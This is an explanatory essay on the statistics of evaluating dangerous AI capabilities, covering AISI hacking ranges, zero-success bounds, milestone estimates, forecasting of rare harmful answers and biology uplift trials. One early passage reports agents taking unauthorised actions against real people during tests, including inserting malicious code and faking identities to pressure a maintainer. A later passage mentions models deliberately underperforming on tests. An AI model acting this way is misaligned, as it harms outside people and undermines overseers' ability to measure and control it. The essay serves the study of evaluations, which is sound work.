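AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and its protocol is a checklist meant to make results depend less on who does the work. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against data leakage, which can happen when the material used to improve a model or scaffold overlaps with the test. They fix obvious faults, try the main prompting techniques and report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. These steps should prevent many false gains, but no checklist can ensure that a team thinks of the best method.

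The protocol also accounts for differences between attackers. Some can build complicated scaffolds, some know the subject well enough to recognise a good answer, and some can afford to run many copies of a model at once. AISI also hopes to use elicitation for forecasting, since what a model achieves today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will be able to do.

To imitate a capable attacker, AISI used to give models open internet access in hacking tests, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in late July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer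 refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most testing, with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Models had routinely been given internet access in hacking tests, but researchers now have to justify it.

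Real attackers don't face a test's limits on internet access. If a model can't download a tool or look up a newly published weakness, its test score may fall while the attacker's chance of success stays the same, which widens the elicitation gap. AISI hopes to limit the loss by controlling access in detail rather than cutting it off. The size of the loss is hard to guess. In OpenAI's 2025 hacking tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. A year later, Mythos 5 used the internet far more inventively.

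Open internet access can also make scores misleadingly high. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions to its hacking puzzles, because a model could have copied the answers. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs built on an earlier one, so the formula for independent attempts would not apply to them.

AISI could estimate how much the restrictions reduce performance by giving an older, less capable model the same tasks with and without open internet access. That would be safer than repeating the comparison with Mythos 5, but it would probably understate the difference, since a stronger model is likely to benefit more from the internet.

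## What does it show if a model never succeeds in testing?

Limits on internet access might lower a model's score slightly or to zero. Zeros are common even without such limits, as in OpenAI's 2025 tests on simulated networks. A zero can mean that the model can't do the task, or that it succeeds so rarely that the testers stopped before they saw a success. The difference matters because, in the second case, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed.

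A model's success rate is almost never exactly zero, since even UNIFORM, the program that types random tokens, could in principle write a working attack. In practice, a model is "unable" if its success rate is too low to matter at any number of attempts someone could realistically make. Testers who have seen only failures therefore need to know how high the rate could still be.

### How high the rate could still be

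A model with a single-attempt success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With a rate of 10%, it fails ten in a row 35% of the time. At 26% the chance drops to 5%, where statisticians conventionally start to rule rates out. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails ten times in testing could still have a success rate of 26%. At that rate, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts.

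In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors the rule of three: after n cases without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had an adverse event with a procedure, for samples of more than 30.

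| Attempts, all failed | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 5% |

The exact calculation is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also gave the range of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview's three successes in ten. The interval excludes true rates below about 7%, because three or more successes in ten would then happen less than 2.5% of the time, and rates above about 65%, because three or fewer would be equally unlikely. With zero successes in ten, the lower limit is 0%, so testers can put the full 5% on the upper side, which gives an upper limit of 26%. Testers who keep to 2.5% get 31%.

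These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and share one success rate. Kaur points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that tests of harmful requests often use families of similar prompts. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100.

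The 95% means that, over many uses, the method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is under 26%, which depends on a prior, meaning what someone believed about the rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no successes. After ten failures, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 24% across a family of priors that includes the ones statisticians usually treat as neutral.

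Winkler and colleagues recommend combining test results with what is already known. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused the reaction in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. AI testers have less prior knowledge to use, because an older model's success rate is a poor guide to a stronger successor's.

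Assuming the highest plausible success rate for a model that never succeeded is not always cautious, because it can hide the danger a newer model adds. Suppose an old model failed all ten attempts and a new one succeeded in three of ten. A developer who uses the highest plausible rate for the old model, 26%, and the observed rate for the new one, 30%, will conclude that the new model adds almost no danger. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a medical test that had produced no false positives in about 13,000 newborns before one baby tested positive. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate put the baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

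### When a failure counts as evidence

How far ten failures should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a capable model would have been to produce them. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model has the capability) / P(result if it lacks the capability)

The odds that a model has a capability after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of having the capability, and a model that lacks it never passes. If a capable model would pass 30% of the time, ten failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.028, and the probability that the model is capable falls to about 3%. If a capable model would pass only 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.90 and the probability falls only to about 47%.

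Repeated failures also do little to distinguish between two very low success rates. By Kaur's formulas, 520 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but cut the odds of a 0.1% rate over a 0.05% rate by only about a quarter.

This reasoning assumes that a capable model would sometimes pass this particular test. If the scaffold crashes on every run, a capable model also fails ten times out of ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failures provide no evidence. Testers can check by running the same procedure on a model they know to have the capability. This is a positive control, as when a laboratory checks a virus test on a blood sample known to contain the virus. A single genuine success needs no such control, because it shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

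Kaur writes q1 for the rate at which a procedure gets a success from a model with the capability, and q0 for the rate at which it gets one from a model without it. The likelihood ratio of n failures is then

((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

If a model with the capability passes 90% of the time (q1) and a model without it passes 10% of the time (q0), each failure divides the odds that the tested model has the capability by nine. If q0 is instead 85%, perhaps because the marker accepts almost anything, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know how often a model without the capability passes, as well as the success rate on the control. Kaur writes that laboratories often build reference models that could serve as controls but almost never report their success rates.

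The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues and of Taylor and colleagues are useful controls for elicitation methods because the researchers know what each model can do. But even if a control succeeds 90% of the time, the test could still miss a model that is only just capable. If the control was cooperative, the test could also miss a capable model that deliberately underperforms. For the most advanced models, there may also be no stronger model to use as a control.

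*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing with danger measured on a single scale. The highest level that any test detects is only a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r above a threshold, and a system has passed the threshold by a distance d, the chance that every test misses the crossing is exp(−r × d). With a sensitivity of 2 and a distance of 0.5, that chance is 37%. If no test covers the region above the threshold, r is zero and the testers are certain to miss the crossing. Both r and d are hard to estimate in practice, but the formula shows why a model's repeated failures on badly targeted tests are not reassuring.

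### Multiplying the chances of passing each stage

To show that a success rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which is impractical if each attempt takes hours. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate rates too low to observe. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested two of these methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

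In the milestone method, testers divide a task into stages that a model must complete in order. For each stage, they start the model as if it had already finished the earlier ones, either from a solution that a person wrote or from one of the model's own successful runs. They run it many times from there and record how often it completes the stage. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

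P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has three stages and the model completes each one 10% of the time, so its success rate on the whole task is 0.1%. In 100 attempts at the whole task, the testers have a 90% chance of seeing no success. In 100 runs at each stage, they should see about ten successes per stage, which is enough for a rough estimate. Højmark and colleagues proved that, with the same number of samples, the estimate from stages never varies more than the estimate from whole attempts, provided the model can only complete the task by passing through every stage.

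They then tested the method on ten tasks using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 complete attempts per task and 100 runs per stage. When an attempt counted as a success only if the model got every stage right in the set order, the true success rate fell within the estimate's margin of error on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it would for an attacker, the true rate fell within the margin on only three, and the estimates for the other seven were too low.

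On a puzzle that led the model through a series of folders, the milestone estimate was 39% and the actual success rate was 79%. On the hardest task, which involved modifying a program twice, the estimate was 0.1% with an upper limit of 0.3%, but the model got the right final answer in 3 of 100 attempts. Even with so few successes, the low end of the 95% interval for the actual rate is about 0.6%, above the estimate's upper limit.

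The underestimate comes from successes that don't follow the testers' route. A model may do the stages in a different order, skip one, or find an approach nobody planned for. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose stages depended on one another, which should have favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on complex tasks. Such errors seem likely in network hacking, since there is often more than one way in.

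### Charging the model for an expert's help

When a model is stuck at a stage, milestones alone can't give a useful estimate of its success rate, so Phuong and colleagues proposed "expert best-of-N". At each step the model writes N possible next actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. A pick further down the list means the model received more help. If the expert picks number i, the testers count log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

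If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144. But the formula halves the estimate even when the model's first choice was right, so a model that makes ten correct choices in a row with no real help gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the success rate on all ten of their tasks, and that its estimates had little relation to the actual rates. In one trivial task, the model had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, which is 100% halved eight times. The error would probably have been larger if they had included the runs that failed even with the expert's help.

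No correction factor can fix this, because adding easy steps to an easy task lowers its estimate without making it harder. An easy task and a hard one can therefore end up with the same estimate. Expert best-of-N can still show whether a model ever proposes the right action at a difficult step, but the figure it produces is not a success rate. Both methods underestimate the success rate, which is worse than overestimating it for anyone trying to rule out danger. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods that physicists and engineers use to simulate rare events.

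### What a failure erases

Phuong and colleagues also applied the milestone method to "Implement paper", a four-stage task on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every stage. They combined the results using a uniform prior for each stage and reported that the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

Multiplying the four 26% upper bounds would give about 1 in 220. That figure is too pessimistic because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. All four rates would have to be at their upper bounds at once, and a model with those rates would fail all 40 runs only about once in 160,000 tests.

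A bound as low as 1 in 2,700 has a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a tiny calculated probability is suspect when the calculation is more likely than that to contain a mistake. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a route to the goal that the testers overlooked, and it would succeed 5% of the time by that route, this alone adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, which is more than the bound allows in total. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that testers overlook routes more than 1% of the time.

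The bound also covers only one attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how far the same 40 failures can rule out success through repeated attempts. The answer depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four stages, each with a 5% success rate, and the model gets 100 tries at individual stages. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about 0.06%. If it keeps every stage it has completed, it needs only four successes in 100 tries, and its chance rises to about 74%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 40 test runs about 13% of the time.

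Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used Gemini's test results to calculate how many attempts it could make before its chance of finishing could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if no progress is lost. A hacker who breaks into one machine and can return to it later is closer to the second case, unless the defenders notice and remove them.

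Both numbers assume that the stages are the only route, that the model never does better during a real attack than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and that no hidden factor makes several tries succeed together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weren't tested in the runs.

Partial progress helps show how close a model is to completing a task it has never completed. A model that completes the first three stages every time and then fails the last one ten times could still have a success rate of 26% on the whole task. A model that fails every stage ten times is much less likely to be close to succeeding, even though it has also completed the task zero times in ten. This is why AISI's average number of steps completed on The Last Ones is informative even for models that never finish.

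The difficulty of the steps matters as well as their number, though. A model that completes 31 of 32 steps can still be far from succeeding if the last step requires a skill it lacks. It would help to know where the failed runs stopped. If they all stopped at the same step, the model probably has one specific weakness, which a better tool or a short hint might overcome. If they stopped at many different steps, the model is more likely to be making occasional errors, and with enough attempts one run may avoid them all.

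### Forecasting rare answers from the ten likeliest prompts

When a company serves millions of people, a harmful answer that never appeared in 1,000 test prompts may appear in a million real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for measuring the probability that each test prompt will get a harmful answer. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still get one once in 10,000 tries.

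Testers begin with a sample of prompts like the ones they expect in real use. They estimate each prompt's probability of success, p, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The testers fit the line, extend it to a smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

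On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the best prompt's probability by a constant. Suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds one time in 10^6, and the best of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the best of 10,000 prompts will succeed about 0.2% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Yet none of the 1,000 tested prompts would have been likely to produce a harmful answer in a few tries.

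Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how effective the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger.

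Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is not quite what matters. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much.

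Extreme-value forecasting is better suited to harmful answers than to long tasks. The tests on 19 substances mostly measured the model's willingness, meaning how often it would give up information despite its training to refuse. For a 32-step attack, testers can't compute the probability of success directly. The method can extrapolate from small but measurable success rates, but if every task has failed every time, the score is undefined because it would require the logarithm of zero. When too few prompts had worked in 100 answers, Jones and colleagues had to sample 500.

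### Failures at a small budget

An upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to the conditions of the test, including the token budget. The agent that built power-circuit simulations passed 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. Ten runs at that limit would have had about an 81% chance of all failing, and a tester would then have correctly put the success rate below 26%. At twice the limit, the agent passed about half of its runs.

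More failures at a low token limit don't show how often a model would succeed with more tokens. A tester who set the limit on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, too few for any model so far to finish, could run a model a million times, see no successes, and conclude that its success rate at that budget is below 3 in a million. The same model might finish three attempts in ten with 100 million tokens. The bound would be correct but useless for estimating the risk from an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

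Inferring failure at a lower token limit from failure at a higher one is safer than the reverse. A run that fails with 100 million tokens had not succeeded by 10 million, so ten failures at the higher limit count as ten failures at every lower one. The exception is a model that plans differently when it knows its budget is small.

Testers can get some idea of whether a larger budget would help from how the failed runs ended. If most were still completing new steps when they reached the limit, a larger budget would probably help, and the lack of successes is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. If most gave up early or kept returning to the same mistaken idea, the limit probably didn't stop them, though a better scaffold might still help. Neither pattern gives a success rate for the larger budget, and even ten long runs would give a better estimate of that rate than any number of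 short ones.

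## How quickly do models go from never succeeding to succeeding every time?

A success rate of zero in testing can go out of date quickly, because the next model may succeed. The clearest record of this comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI had made 40 attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens before Mythos Preview, going by the run counts in AISI's April report. None of those attempts succeeded. Mythos Preview then finished three of ten.

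GPT-5.5 came next. AISI originally counted two successes in ten attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports, but in May AISI gave the count as three without explaining the change. The newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview that finished six of ten attempts also finished three of ten at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

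UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that by July four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones. The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with weights due for public release, finished it in one of ten. The best result rose from zero with February's models to seven in ten with July's.

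### What ten attempts can distinguish

It is tempting to say that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good as the older one, since it finished six attempts instead of three. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least that large if the two versions had the same success rate. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts at random, the chance that exactly three would go to the older version is

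C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 120 × 210 / 167,960 = 15%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the more lopsided splits, and the equally lopsided ones in the other direction, gives a total of 37%. Luck alone would therefore produce such a gap more than a third of the time. To tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one in four tests out of five, AISI would need about 45 attempts with each version.

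Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts did not by themselves show that it was better than Claude Opus 4.6, which had none in ten. If the two models had the same success rate, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. For six successes in ten against none, the figure is about 1%. The evidence for Mythos Preview is stronger when its results are compared with all 40 earlier failures together (0.6%), and it also completed more steps on average.

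The newer checkpoint was probably better, because it also solved Cooling Tower. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 to the existence of these two versions. Some benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from the much stronger later one. A success rate reported only under a model's name can therefore combine results from two different versions.

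### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route that its designers planted for models to find. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research department, with no guidance beyond that goal.

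GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at AISI's cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

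A model that succeeds on every attempt may still have a true success rate below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 78% is the 95% lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra. The bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted attempt would have failed. The success counts are too similar to distinguish the two models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed less time and money. According to Zorz's figures, its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

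Each of the three models that AISI tested either failed every time or succeeded every time. The change may have been less abrupt than this suggests, because AISI tested only three models and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from what is now the cheaper of OpenAI's two lines. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI attached several caveats to the successes:

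- It switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The range had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- AISI turned off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

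The last of these probably matters most for the success rate. All three models had the same advantage, so it doesn't explain why only the Astra models got in. But it removed a stage from the attack, so the 12 successes in 12 attempts don't measure how often a model would get through that stage. If a model could get past the outer machines only half the time, its success rate on the intended task would be about 50%. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

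### Why long tasks switch sharply

A small improvement at each step of a long task can make a large difference to the whole. If a task has n required steps, and a model gets past each one with probability s, independently of the others, then

P(whole task) = s^n

On a 32-step task, a model that gets past each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Going from 10% to 90% success on the whole task requires improving from about 93.1% to 99.7% per step, which would be hard to notice in a test of any single step.

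The improvement is larger than it looks, though, because the model's failure rate per step has to fall from about 1 in 14 to 1 in 300. In the item response formula, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by a constant. To go from 10% to 90% success, the odds have to rise 81-fold on a one-step task and about 23-fold on each step of the 32-step task, so the longer task needs about 70% as large a gain in ability. A long chain therefore makes the switch somewhat faster, but it mostly delays the switch until the model is very reliable at every step. The rest of the speed has to come from how fast the models are improving.

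Average success rates over many tasks rise more gradually than success rates on single tasks, because models start succeeding on different tasks at different times. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and a year later GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on them. Success on a single task can be much closer to all or nothing. On AISI's six longest tasks outside the ranges, GPT-5.5 solved five every time when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

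The formula's assumption of equal steps is easy to check against The Last Ones. If an attempt ends at the first step the model can't get past, the average number of completed steps is s + s² + … + s^32. Solving this for s gives the completion rate that each model's average implies:

| Model | Average steps completed | Completion rate if steps were equally hard | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
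| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (first version) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models in July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than the formula implies. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but together they suggest that some later steps are harder than the rest, or that attempts run out of tokens near the end. The formula fails more clearly on Cooling Tower. A model that finishes 32 equally hard steps 30% of the time should finish seven of them 77% of the time, but the first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower at all. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system.

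AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, also stalled, after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

If a single step causes most of the failures, a model's success rate can rise suddenly. Suppose a model gets past each of 31 steps 99.9% of the time and the remaining step 30% of the time. It finishes 29% of its attempts. A better tool or a hint that solved the hard step would raise that to 97% at once, without a new model.

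### Does the scoring create the jump?

Researchers had a similar argument about much weaker language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, and the pattern worried people because nobody could have used the smaller models' scores to predict the jump.

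Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often produced the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. They explained this with the formula for a chain of steps, treating each token of the answer as a step. If a model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly, its chance of getting a long answer exactly right stays near zero and then climbs steeply. When they scored arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. They also found that small models got some answers exactly right, but too rarely for the original tests to show it.

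Wei objected in an essay that year, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for a sum wants the right answer, so credit for a near miss is irrelevant. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring. So the scoring explains many of the jumps, though probably not all of them.

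On The Last Ones, the number of completed steps is the smoother score. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, about as many as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February, Mythos Preview 22 in April, and the leading models 28.5 by July. The average rose steadily, by five to seven steps each time. The completion rate was zero for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then rose to three in ten in April and six or seven in ten by July, so someone who watched only completions would have had no warning before April.

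The average number of steps completed is a warning sign, but it is easy to misread. It rose from 11 in November to 16 in February, and a straight line through those points reaches all 32 steps around the end of 2026. The first full completions came in April, when the average was only 22, because attempts vary and the best ones get much further than the average.

Wei's objection has some force for estimating harm, since an attacker who wants control of the whole network gains little from completing 31 of 32 steps. But an intruder who wants passwords or customer records may get them long before the last step, so the relevant success rate there is the rate of getting as far as the data.

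### One task or many

On a single fixed task, the stage between never succeeding and always succeeding can be so short that a yes-or-no label is wrong for only a few months. Before February's models, "no" fairly described performance on The Last Ones, and "yes" fairly describes both Astra models on Zero Energy. But companies and governments test a model most heavily when it is new and the strongest of its kind, which is when it is most likely to succeed only some of the time. Anthropic had to decide what to do with Mythos Preview when the model had succeeded in three in ten attempts.

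Weaker models go through the same stage later. AISI estimates that the best models with public weights are four to seven months behind the best private ones at hacking. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview succeeded three times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, someone with a copy of the model would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on a network that nobody is monitoring.

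A model that succeeds every time at one task usually succeeds only some of the time at another. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time on The Last Ones and 30% on Cooling Tower in the same month, while it solved AISI's longest separate tasks every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% average on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The 52% average could combine some tasks that the model always solves with others that it never does. Zero Energy tested evasion least, because it had no security team to respond. Adding one would make the task harder, and a model with a perfect record might then succeed half the time or never.

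Testers also have a reason to look for tasks that models complete only some of the time. AISI built harder ranges because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them, and a test that every model fails has the same problem. Success rates between 10% and 90% are therefore more common in published results than they would be in a random sample of the tasks attackers want to do.

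## Whose capability is measured when a model helps a person?

A hacking model can carry out an attack by itself, so it makes sense to credit the model with the success rate. But making a biological weapon requires somebody to obtain materials and work with them by hand, so companies word most of their biological thresholds as claims about people. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic quotes in its report on Mythos Preview, concerned helping a team of entry-level PhD biologists to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, drew criteria from several companies' policies. One criterion is that users succeed "with a given frequency", a success rate across people.

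That rate belongs to a person and a model together. It depends on the person's skill, time and persistence as well as on the model. The model's contribution is the uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% and an expert's from 80% to 85%, both gain five percentage points. But trials often report the risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, which is 2 for the novice and 1.06 for the expert. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the groups.

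### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. The researchers decided beforehand that the main result would be the share who finished three core tasks.

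| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Finished the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (about 1.02 to 1.60) |

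The last two intervals are standard approximations from the published counts.

Four people with models finished and five without them did, which is too few to tell us much about which group did better. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval is wide enough that models could have cut a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them.

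Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds or had no effect. The trial would detect no effect 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. By the likelihood ratio from the discussion of repeated failures, the null result should lower their belief in the doubling only from 50% to about 40%. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate.

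The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. Four of the 77 people in the model group finished, so the group's true completion rate was probably no higher than about 13%. That is well below the planned 40%, and below the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. So the 2025 models didn't enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks.

The models do seem to have helped somewhat. The model group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and finished growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

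### Models help more on paper

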